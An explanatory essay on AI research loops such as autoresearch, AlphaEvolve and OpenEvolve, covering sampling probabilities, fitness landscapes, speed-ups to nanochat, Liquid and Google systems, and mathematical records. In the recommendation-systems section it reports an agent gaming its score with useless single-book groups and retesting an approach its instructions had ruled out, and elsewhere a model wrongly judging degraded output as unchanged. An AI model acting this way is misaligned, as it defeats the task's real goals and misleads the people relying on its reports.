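Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt produces a particular idea, and suppose the loop makes *n* independent attempts. All of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 700, then *P* is about 88%. A developer who asked the model once would have a 0.3% chance of seeing the idea, and might reasonably conclude the model couldn't come up with it. If the idea were ten times rarer, 700 attempts would find it only 19% of the time. The formula also applies to unlikely errors, such as a lucky measurement.

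Brown and colleagues found large effects of this kind. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. On a benchmark of real software issues, another model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Current models solve far more on the first attempt, but the formula also applies to them on harder problems.

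The share of problems solved often grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. One would expect this if the problems vary widely in difficulty. A hundred attempts are enough to find many of the ideas that have a 1 in 100 chance of turning up on each attempt, while those with a 1 in 1,000 chance take about a thousand. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness of repeated sampling, because each further gain takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

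A loop can get more attempts from each model call by having the model write search programs. Each program looks for good constructions and can test a great many of them without calling the model again. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve this way.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but a language model's attempts can be very repetitive. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model alter a small program, then alter the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change without measuring whether it was an improvement. They ran this process 150 times, using 50 different wordings of the request. In 87% of runs, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, and most of its changes only swapped details such as "left" for "right". Random mutation, the older method, produced about 143.

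If 93% of the 700 attempts in the earlier calculation repeated old structures, only 49 would be new. The chance of finding a new structure with *p* = 0.003 would fall from 88% to about 14%. This is a rough illustration, because Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny programming language and left out the score, which might push a real loop towards new structures. The wording of the request also mattered a lot, as the model produced an average of 140 structures when asked for "exploratory modifications" but fewer than two when asked for "a small mutation". Models that reasoned before answering explored more.

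### Keeping partial gains

Some results need several things to be right at the same time, and then even a huge number of independent attempts is not enough. Simon uses the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The chance of opening it with one random guess is

(1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

A billion guesses would still leave only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of success. But suppose the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting. A thief can now solve one dial at a time. Random guessing takes 100 tries per dial on average, so the whole safe takes about

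10 × 100 = 1,000 tries.

Simon's own figure is 500 because he assumes that the thief tries the settings in order and never repeats one. In a research loop, an improvement in the score acts as the click, and the keep rule leaves that dial in place while the loop works on the others.

Many tasks give no feedback on partial progress. He and colleagues compare research loops to fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software to make it crash. Very few inputs cause a crash, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would get almost no information from each attempt. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and they build on inputs that reached somewhere new. One fuzzer, Angora, also measures how close an input came to satisfying each condition in the code. In a test on one program, this method satisfied 97.0% of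 the conditions, compared with 77.4% for random changes.

He and colleagues argue that research loops need a similar signal of partial progress. It has to take few resources to measure, rise when the research is actually getting closer to a discovery, and be hard to game. They don't yet have a signal that works for research in general. In a simulated physics world, an agent that tracked what it had learned and where it had not yet looked discovered a hidden law that agents focused on the final result had missed. This is encouraging, but it is only one demonstration.

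Plain sampling did as well as evolutionary search in many of the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues and by Smith, which is surprising if keeping partial gains is so powerful. One likely reason is that partial gains can also build up inside a single candidate. In the mathematical problems that Gideoni and colleagues used, a candidate may be a program that runs its own numerical search and returns the best list of numbers it found. The model can write this program in one attempt, and the program then does the step-by-step improvement. A capable model may also often be able to write most of the solution at once, which leaves few parts to solve step by step.

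Gideoni and colleagues expect iteration to help more on problems like the kissing number, where a good answer has to extend a known construction, which models tend not to do on their first attempt. Their results don't confirm this. Both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on that problem, even though ShinkaEvolve was the only one of the three methods that favoured high-scoring programs. On other problems, a very simple way of keeping gains has been enough. The loop in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) kept only its best program, called the model once per iteration, and broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

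### Ideas from other fields, and ideas that people skip

A team that writes compilers probably knows much less about statistics or biology. If a standard method from one of those fields would solve the team's problem, the model may propose it. This is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the other steps.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the chemical formulas of materials that were missing from its training data. Some versions were also trained on examples about DNA sequences. There were always 4,000 of these examples, but the researchers varied how many of the sequences had no close relative in the set. Versions trained on more of these one-off sequences generally predicted more materials correctly. The best of them slightly outperformed a version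 trained only on materials, although it had also seen twice as many examples in that stage of training. A version trained only on DNA did much worse. Knowledge of another field seems to have helped, but only in combination with knowledge of the field in question. The experiment tested training rather than research loops, so it supports this step only indirectly.

A loop can also try ideas that look bad. An engineer who gives an idea a 1 in 300 chance of working won't spend an afternoon on it, and will usually be right. At five minutes per experiment, a loop can test 300 such ideas in 25 hours, and on average one of them will work. It may also retry something that experts ruled out years ago on different hardware. But models have blind spots too, as the repetitive programs in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment show. A loop is most likely to help where the model's habits differ from the developers'.

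### Can a model go beyond its training data?

A common objection is that a language model can only return what was in the text it was trained on. Smith comes close to this view, concluding that the loops only selected from what the model had already learned.

The objection also has a mathematical version. Uzunoglu and colleagues start from a 2024 analysis by Kalai and Vempala of why language models make false statements. It assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so a model that makes a statement not found in its data will almost always be wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that under these assumptions discovery is practically impossible for any learning method.

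They replace the assumption with a more realistic one. A chemist who knows which materials exist can make reasonable guesses about which others might, so some unseen statements are much more plausible than the rest. Let *γ* be the probability that one of the model's guesses within this plausible group is correct. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements is then

*γ* / (1 − *γ*).

The model makes one discovery for every false statement if *γ* is one half, and one for every 99 false statements if *γ* is 0.01. Discoveries and false statements both come from guesses about things the model has not seen, so the model could avoid these false statements only by not guessing, and then it would discover nothing.

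A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is not much use on its own. In a loop with a reliable evaluator, the 99 failures can be discarded, and the only loss is the time spent measuring them. This is the main answer to the objection. The training data affects which ideas the model is likely to propose, but the evaluator determines which of them work, and that information doesn't have to be in the training data.

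Keeping candidates also changes what the model is likely to propose. After a dozen accepted changes, the model's input includes a program that did not exist when the model was trained, along with scores that nobody had measured before. An idea that had almost no chance of being proposed in the first cycle may be an obvious next step by then.

A result can be new even if all its parts are old. Smith's program DALE combines two textbook techniques with a way of choosing its starting patterns that Smith found in no existing tool. The blunt objection that language models can't produce anything new is also hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention, for example, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a researcher found with a language model in July 2026.

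The objection is still right that a loop never finds a candidate the model never proposes. If *p* = 0, then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is zero for any number of attempts. Brown and colleagues saw this with the eight Pythia models, which were probably trained on little code. None of them solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right program, but a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is in practice the same as none. The search space can also rule out an idea completely, as the rewritten uncertainty inequality showed.

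Some concepts may be out of reach until a model has seen examples. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether small language models trained on arithmetic without zero could work out the concept themselves. They could not, but they improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned from ordinary language needed about half as many examples. The models were the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of where the limit is for current models.

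### Two changes that help only together

For a loop to succeed, the model needs a realistic chance of proposing the idea, the loop has to reward partial progress, and it has to be practical to run enough measurements. A loop can fail to reward partial progress even with a good model and unlimited measurements.

Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds to search a large table. One possible change is to store the table in compressed form. Another is to use a comparison method that works directly on compressed data. Invented timings for the four versions are:

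| | Old comparison | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed table | 100 ms | 115 ms |
| Compressed table | 108 ms | 70 ms |

The program has to unpack each entry before comparing it if it has only the compressed table, and compress each entry first if it has only the new comparison. Either change alone makes the program slower, so a greedy loop always rejects it and stays at 100 milliseconds.

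The loop can get past this only if the model makes both changes in one edit, as with the new memory layout in the sorting example. If each change has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing and they are independent, an edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both. Over 700 attempts, the loop has about a 7% chance of producing such an edit. If the loop kept the compressed table despite the slower time, it would need about 100 attempts to find the first change and another 100 to find the second.

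A language model often does better than this because its changes are not independent. It may propose compression as part of a plan that includes the matching comparison, and then it will write both. The model that repaired five planted errors in one edit had the same advantage. AIDE loses some of this advantage by allowing only one change per improvement.

Biologists have studied this problem in evolution for decades. They imagine a landscape in which each point is a possible set of genes, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of a point is how well an organism with those genes reproduces. For a research loop, the points are candidates and the height is the score. A peak is a candidate that no single change improves. A greedy loop that makes one change at a time climbs to a peak and stays there, even if a much higher one exists elsewhere.

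Biologists call two changes that each hurt alone but help together reciprocal sign epistasis. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, such a pair can create a valley that many kinds of populations cannot cross. A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains at least one such pair. Without one, a greedy loop that tries enough single changes will reach the top from anywhere. But such a pair doesn't guarantee several peaks, as Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) note in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. A third change may offer a way around the valley.

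These valleys occur in living organisms. In *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, Kvitek and Sherlock (2011) let yeast evolve in the laboratory and found two mutations that each helped the yeast but were harmful in combination. Once a line of yeast had acquired one, it could no longer benefit from the other. Similarly, the first good change a greedy loop accepts may determine which peak it can reach, which is one reason to launch several independent runs.

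### Searching without following the score

The score can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot in a maze is scored by its distance from the exit. If the only route to the exit first leads away from it, a search that always prefers a smaller distance will send the robot into a dead end and keep it there. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that the steps needed to reach a goal often don't improve the score and may lower it. In most problems nobody knows these steps in advance, so developers can't add credit for them.

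Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed novelty search in *Abandoning Objectives*. It ignores the score during the search and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their experiments on mazes and on teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, novelty search did significantly better than a search that followed the score.

Using novelty alone would be risky for most research loops. There are only so many ways to move through a maze, but there are endless ways to write a different program, and most are useless. The archives in systems like OpenEvolve are a compromise, since they keep unusual programs but still compare scores within each cell.

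*ImprovEvolve* (2026) deals with rugged landscapes by having the model write two functions, one that improves a given solution and one that randomly alters it by an adjustable amount. The surrounding program alternates between them, so a solution has a chance to recover from a harmful alteration through local improvement.

### When measurements are too expensive

If each attempt has a chance *p* of producing a particular idea, finding that idea takes 1/*p* independent attempts on average. With one measurement per attempt, the expected total time and cost are those of a single measurement divided by *p*. For *p* = 0.003, this is about 333 measurements, which take 28 hours on one machine at five minutes each. If each measurement were a week-long laboratory experiment, running them one at a time would take more than six years. Running them in parallel would save time but not money.

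*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central difference between fields. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate at almost no cost, often as soon as the model has written it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question. Developers can use a cheaper substitute, such as a simulation, but the score may no longer reflect what they want. They can also raise *p* with a better model or a more helpful description of the problem, and doubling *p* saves as much as halving the cost of every measurement.

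## Scores for speed and training loss: improving code that experts had tuned

Running time and training loss suit research loops because a computer can measure both within minutes or hours, and nobody has to judge the result. Engineers have spent years lowering these numbers by hand, so a loop that starts from their code must beat a strong baseline.

### How autoresearch compares unlike changes

The agent in autoresearch may edit one file, which contains a simplified version of nanochat, Karpathy's program for training small language models. It can change the network's design, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers) or the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment).

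The five-minute limit makes these changes comparable, even though they affect training in different ways. If a candidate doubles the size of the model and each training step takes twice as long, only half as many steps fit in five minutes. The candidate then scores better only if the model learns enough extra from each step to make up for the lost steps. Karpathy excludes start-up and compilation from the five minutes.

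The score is validation loss in bits per byte, which also makes the comparison fair between models that split text into chunks differently. Suppose model A splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 chunks, with an average loss of 3.2 bits per chunk, and model B splits it into 200 chunks, with an average loss of 3.9. A has the lower loss per chunk, but its total loss is 800 bits and B's is 780. B therefore predicts the text better, at 0.78 bits per byte compared with A's 0.80.

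In a launch post quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy writes that the loop commits each change it keeps to a separate Git branch.

### What the loop found in nanochat

Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch on nanochat itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the program ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The experiments used a 12-layer model, which trains quickly. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured nanochat's main score, the time to GPT-2.

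This is how long eight H100 graphics processors take to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. OpenAI needed 168 hours on the hardware of the time. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how the time fell during 2026:

| Date | Main change | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting record | 3.04 |
| 2 February | Less precise but faster arithmetic | 2.91 |
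| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 |
| 3 March | Different training data | 2.02 |
| 9 March | Changes found by autoresearch | 1.80 |

The autoresearch changes cut the time by 11%, compared with the 27% cut that had come from the new training data. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor found that this one worked. The public version of autoresearch could not have switched datasets, because the data is outside its search space.

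gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) retells Karpathy's post about what the agent found. One finding concerned attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token matters for the next prediction. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 73% and 27%. If the program first doubles both scores, the weights become 88% and 12%, so the model concentrates more on the better match. nanochat normalises the vectors from which it calculates the scores, which limits how far apart the scores can be. Karpathy had not added a multiplier to compensate, so the model's attention was too spread out. The agent found multipliers that sharpened it.

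The agent also added the missing regularisation to the value embeddings, extra lookup tables that feed information about each token into the attention layers. Some layers could look back over only a short stretch of text, and the agent found this window too narrow. It corrected settings of AdamW, one of nanochat's optimisers, that control how quickly older training signals fade from its running averages. It also retuned weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights during training, and the weights' starting values.

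All of these are standard parts of building a language model, so the agent found oversights and not new science.

The improvement is larger than the run-to-run noise. Karpathy trained the previous record version seven times, and its test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs missed the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565, although the average passed. Five runs with the autoresearch changes averaged 0.269, higher than the best of the seven, even though they used about 8% less text per model parameter. Karpathy could probably have shortened training a little more, but the validation loss was only just below that of the previous record.

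The changes also transferred from models with 12 layers to models with 24. Any change to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) must transfer across sizes, because *nanochat* calculates most of a model's settings from its number of layers and has to work at every size.

The record measures all the changes together, so it doesn't show which ones were necessary. A loop can even keep harmful changes. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, and then tested removing each component in turn. Its most thorough round of removals, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 training steps by taking out components that made training worse.

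The original loop can also level off well before it reaches the best result possible in five minutes. In an example from *Large Discovery Models* (2026), it lowered the loss from 1.0069 to about 0.9767 in roughly 255 runs and then stopped improving. A newer search system reached 0.9342 with the same type of processor and the same time limit, a reduction 2.4 times as large.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts the nanochat speed-up as anecdotal evidence of how much agents can accelerate AI research. It considers public contests like the NanoGPT speedrun especially useful, because researchers can compare agents' contributions with the progress people made over time.

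### Shopify's Liquid

Lütke has used autoresearch on at least two kinds of problem. According to Fortune, the loop ran 37 experiments overnight on an AI model for Shopify's internal data and improved the model's performance by 19%. Lütke's work on Liquid, Shopify's template engine, is better documented. Liquid fills in the placeholders in a page design to produce a finished web page. Lütke created it in 2005, and hundreds of people have contributed to it since.

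*3 posts tagged “autoresearch”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 120 experiments produced 93 commits in two days. Together, the commits made Liquid's parsing and rendering 53% faster on the benchmark, with 61% fewer memory allocations. The agent had 974 unit tests to check that Liquid still worked.

Each change was small. Liquid had used pattern matching to find the next tag in a template. The agent replaced this with a search for a single byte, which was about 40% faster and reduced parsing time by about 12%. It also stored the numbers from 0 to 999 as text in advance, which saved 267 memory allocations per render. Experienced programmers know tricks like these but rarely have time to try a hundred of them.

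Lütke submitted the work as a pull request, a proposal to change shared code. Willison's post doesn't report whether Shopify merged it or whether live shops became faster, so the evidence is limited to the benchmark the agent was optimising.

In another case from Willison's posts, Dan Woods had Claude Code run 90 experiments to make a language model that takes up 209 GB on disk run on a laptop with 48 GB of memory. The resulting program generated more than 5.5 tokens per second, in part because it stored most of the model's numbers in 2 bits each. Claude judged the output indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version. Woods later found that the 2-bit version had broken the model's ability to call other software, and switched to 4 bits, which lowered the speed to 4.36 tokens per second.

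### Google's infrastructure

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its production systems. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in 2025, it said the system had found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It said AlphaEvolve had also made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%.

In an update from May 2026, Google DeepMind reports that engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, Google's AI chips. The next generation includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve also helped find better rules for which data to remove from fast memory when it fills up. This took two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

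AlphaEvolve also improved the rules that Spanner, Google's database, uses to merge data. Spanner collects new data in batches and merges them later, so it writes the same data to storage more than once. If storing 1 GB causes 10 GB of writing, the write amplification is 10. The new rules reduced write amplification by 20%, which would save 2 GB of writing in this example. AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers also reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

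A change must pass a harder test than a benchmark before Google builds it into a chip or a database. But Google DeepMind chose these successes to promote a product that Google sells. The update omits costs and failure rates, and for most of the changes it doesn't explain how well engineers had tuned the earlier versions.

### Computer-systems research

More detail is available from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, who applied research loops, mainly OpenEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. This excludes the time people spent preparing the problem and the evaluator, which ranged from a few hours to a few days. The results included several failures to beat the best known method:

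| Problem | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing load between graphics processors | A laboratory's private program | Same balance in 3.7 ms instead of 19.6 ms |
| Using cheap, interruptible cloud machines | Best published policy | 7% higher savings on average |
| The same problem across several regions | The researchers' extension of that policy | 26% lower cost |
| Placing AI models on graphics processors | Published method | 18.5% lower cost |
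| Reordering tables for language-model queries | Published method | Similar quality, 3 times as fast |
| Ordering database transactions | Best published algorithm | Same algorithm |
| Moving data between clouds | Best published method | Same cost |
| Compressing a language model | Work in progress | Similar size, 14.2% worse predictions |

Some figures in the paper conflict. For example, its summary table gives a twofold speed-up for load balancing, but the detailed account gives a fivefold one.

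The load-balancing problem comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If several heavily used experts are on the same processor, that processor becomes overloaded. The open-source program that OpenEvolve started from placed the experts one at a time and took 540 milliseconds. The private program sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag. For example, if six experts have loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, three processors first receive the experts with loads of 6, 5 and 4. The second round runs in reverse and gives the same processors 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so each has a total load of 7.

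OpenEvolve found the zigzag without access to the private program, and Cheng and colleagues think the Gemini models are very unlikely to have seen that program in training. But the general idea is old, and sports leagues use it when teams take turns choosing players. The zigzag didn't help at first and sometimes made the balance worse. Large gains came only after OpenEvolve used it in several stages of the program, and a greedy loop could have discarded it before then.

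The cloud problem shows a more gradual improvement. Cloud companies sell spare machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any time, and moving to another machine causes a delay. When a job falls behind schedule, the published policy uses any cheap machine it can get, even one that is likely to disappear soon. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the cheap machines have been recently, and waits if they look unreliable and there is time to spare. OpenEvolve needed 389 iterations to develop this policy. It searched with 30% of the recorded data on machine availability, and the researchers calculated the final 7% on the full dataset, including that 30%, so the result isn't a pure test on held-out data.

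For transaction ordering, the model probably reproduced the published algorithm from a paper in its training data. Cheng and colleagues then dropped the original limits on running time and advance information, and OpenEvolve found schedules that were 34% shorter. The result is useful for this easier problem, but the published algorithm has to work within the original limits.

### Recommendation systems

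Most of these searches used simulators that could score a candidate quickly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower search, in which their team at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of its book-recommendation system.

One part turns each book into a list of 128 numbers, so that software can recommend the books with the most similar lists. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six most similar books. Engineers had spent four working weeks on a version that scored 3.79%. The loop eventually reached 6.90%, 1.82 times the engineers' score. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors.

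The loop learned a better way to represent purchases only after advice from a second agent, which intervenes when the search stalls. The main agent had made no progress for five experiments while combining features that another program had already compressed. The second agent told it to represent explicitly which books people buy together, and within three experiments the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, according to Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a Chinese article about the deployment. Without being asked, the main agent also designed a fallback that uses only a book's text, which increased the number of books covered 5.8 times.

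The agent was much worse at learning from failures. In the other part of the system, the instructions included a warning that 100 passes through the training data caused overfitting and should not be tested again, but the agent tested this at least six more times. In one run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator timed out, and the agent continued until a person stepped in.

The agent also never checked whether its score was a good measure. This part of the system sorts books into nested groups, and the score measures how similar the books in each group are. The agent raised the score by creating more groups, many of which contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The team added restrictions, and the final score was 2.1 times that of a hand-tuned version. But none of the 15 runs met the team's targets for similarity, genre purity and group size at the same time.

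Chandran and colleagues measured the recommendation gain on past purchases, which doesn't show that customers would buy more books. Two other projects tested their results on live users. The loop in *RecEvolve* (2026) produced candidates that improved a recommender system's performance in live traffic. In *MLE Agents*, Raj (2026) describes a search-ranking loop that accepted 325 of 1,097 changes. Its best model increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a live comparison with the existing model. Raj's team had found that gains on stored data did not always appear with live users, so they designed the score to match live results more closely.

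These projects also suggest why experts' code still has room for improvement. *RecEvolve* attributes this to a lack of time, since engineers rarely return to a model's configuration after launch. Several changes in Raj's project were new network designs from the wider industry and research literature that the team had never tried.

### Is this only AutoML?

Some of the nanochat changes, such as the AdamW settings, are numbers that a classical tuning program could also have adjusted. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) states the criticism that agents offer little beyond existing tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design.

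Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on autoresearch itself. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each and ran every method three times. The classical methods could change 14 settings, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, within ranges the researchers chose. One of these methods, TPE, looks for settings that are more common in good trials than in the rest. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those that worked. One type of language-model agent could change the same 14 settings, and another could rewrite the whole training file. The researchers later repeated some of the tests with stronger language models.

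All methods started from a loss of about 0.991. The main results were:

| Method | What it could change | Average best loss |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole training file | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole training file | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
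| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The criticism is well supported for settings. The agent that could change only the 14 settings made tiny adjustments, barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. The same model did much better when it could edit the code. Claude Opus 4.6 did better still and effectively tied with TPE, since the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs.

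The best method combined the two approaches. CMA-ES proposed settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model could replace the proposal after seeing what CMA-ES had learned. In one trial, the model chose an attention pattern that used less memory and changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. Limiting the model's influence helped. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, although Ferreira and colleagues ran this version only twice.

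The comparison favoured the language models by not counting the time they took to respond. But it also held them back, because they had to return a complete file or a list of settings without using tools to test their ideas or search the literature. AI companies have since released much stronger models than Opus 4.6.

The classical methods also had help, because Karpathy had already named the 14 settings in the code. None of them is a multiplier for the attention scores or a separate regularisation setting for the value embeddings, so TPE could not have found either oversight by tuning them. If someone had added those two settings, TPE could probably have found good values for them.

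Changes to the code may also allow larger gains. *Large Discovery Models* attributes its loss of 0.9342 to the program changes that the search kept. This loss is far below any in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, although the two experiments used different processors and starting points.

The Amazon deployment provides a more direct comparison. Sina reports that a loop that could change only settings scored 3.73%, slightly below the engineers' 3.79%. The score reached 6.90% only when the agent could rewrite the whole training program. But that version also had the agent that suggested new directions and another that repaired code before each experiment, so the freedom to change the code may not explain the entire gain.

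## Scores that can be checked exactly: new mathematical constructions and algorithms

Running time and training loss vary between measurements, and a gain on one machine or model may not transfer to another. Some mathematical problems have neither difficulty. The goal in these problems is to find an object, such as an arrangement of circles or a set of whole numbers, and a short program can check whether the object meets the requirements and how good it is.

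### Why a list of circles is a proof

In the circle-packing problem, the aim is to place a given number of circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program outputs a centre (*x*, *y*) and a radius *r* for each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle stays inside the square, which means that *x* and *y* both lie between *r* and 1 − *r*. It then checks for every pair of circles that

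(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² ≥ (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)².

If the list passes, its score is the sum of the radii.

For example, four circles of radius 0.25 can go in the corners, with a fifth of radius 0.1 in the middle. The fifth circle fits because the squared distance from its centre to the centre of each corner circle is 0.125, which is more than (0.25 + 0.1)² = 0.1225. The radii add up to 1.1, so this list proves that the best packing of five circles scores at least 1.1, and anyone can confirm it by hand. With a radius of 0.11, the fifth circle would overlap the others, because 0.36² = 0.1296 is more than 0.125.

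The proof holds whether the program found the list by a lucky guess or a long calculation, so a developer can launch a hundred runs and keep the best result without worrying that chance inflated its score.

### FunSearch's cap set

FunSearch's best-known result, from 2023, is of this kind. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 strings of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line. The largest cap set of these strings that mathematicians had found had 496 strings, and FunSearch found one with 512. For any two strings, exactly one third string completes a line, so the evaluator only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third string is not also in the set.

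*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the result as hard to reproduce, since only 4 of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it. This is a fair objection to the method, and it matters to anyone paying for the runs, but it doesn't affect the cap set itself, which anyone can check.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

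AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7, but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers. According to Google DeepMind, it also improved the records for 13 other matrix sizes or types.

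Google DeepMind (2025) describes Strassen's method as the previous best "in this setting". The qualification is important because an older method also uses 48. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a shortcut for combining a row *a* with a column *b*:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + *a*₄*b*₄ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) + (*a*₃ + *b*₄)(*a*₄ + *b*₃) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃*a*₄ − *b*₁*b*₂ − *b*₃*b*₄.

Each of the last four products involves only the row or only the column, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. The 16 entries of the result then take 2 multiplications each, and the four rows and four columns take 2 each, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

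Winograd's shortcut works only if *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the shortcut fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method does not depend on this. Applied recursively five times, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with about 255 million (48⁵) multiplications, compared with about 282 million (49⁵) for Strassen's method.

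*Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) raises another objection. Most matrices in practice contain real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Depending on how many of the 48 multiplications were complex, the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. Other researchers have since removed this problem by finding a method with 48 multiplications that uses only fractions. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as the record for both complex numbers and fractions, and 47 as unsolved. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the best possible, but warns that someone might reach 47 through more computing power rather than new mathematical insight.

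### One more sphere in eleven dimensions

The kissing number in three dimensions is 12, as Isaac Newton believed in 1694. In eleven dimensions it is still unknown. Mikhail Ganzhinov had constructed an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

The number of spheres would be a poor score for the search because it can't show partial progress from 592 to 593. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the evaluator instead fixed the number of spheres and allowed them to overlap. Each pair whose centres were a distance *d* < 2 apart added 2 − *d* to a penalty. A total penalty of zero would mean a valid arrangement. Rounding errors usually leave a tiny remainder, but once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

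Davis doubts that the extra sphere is worth much. Ganzhinov's 592 took up one paragraph of a 26-page study of symmetry that also improved the figures for two other dimensions, and Davis expects that approach to be more fruitful. The known bounds that Georgiev and colleagues listed in November 2025 still allowed any answer from 593 to 868 for eleven dimensions.

### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

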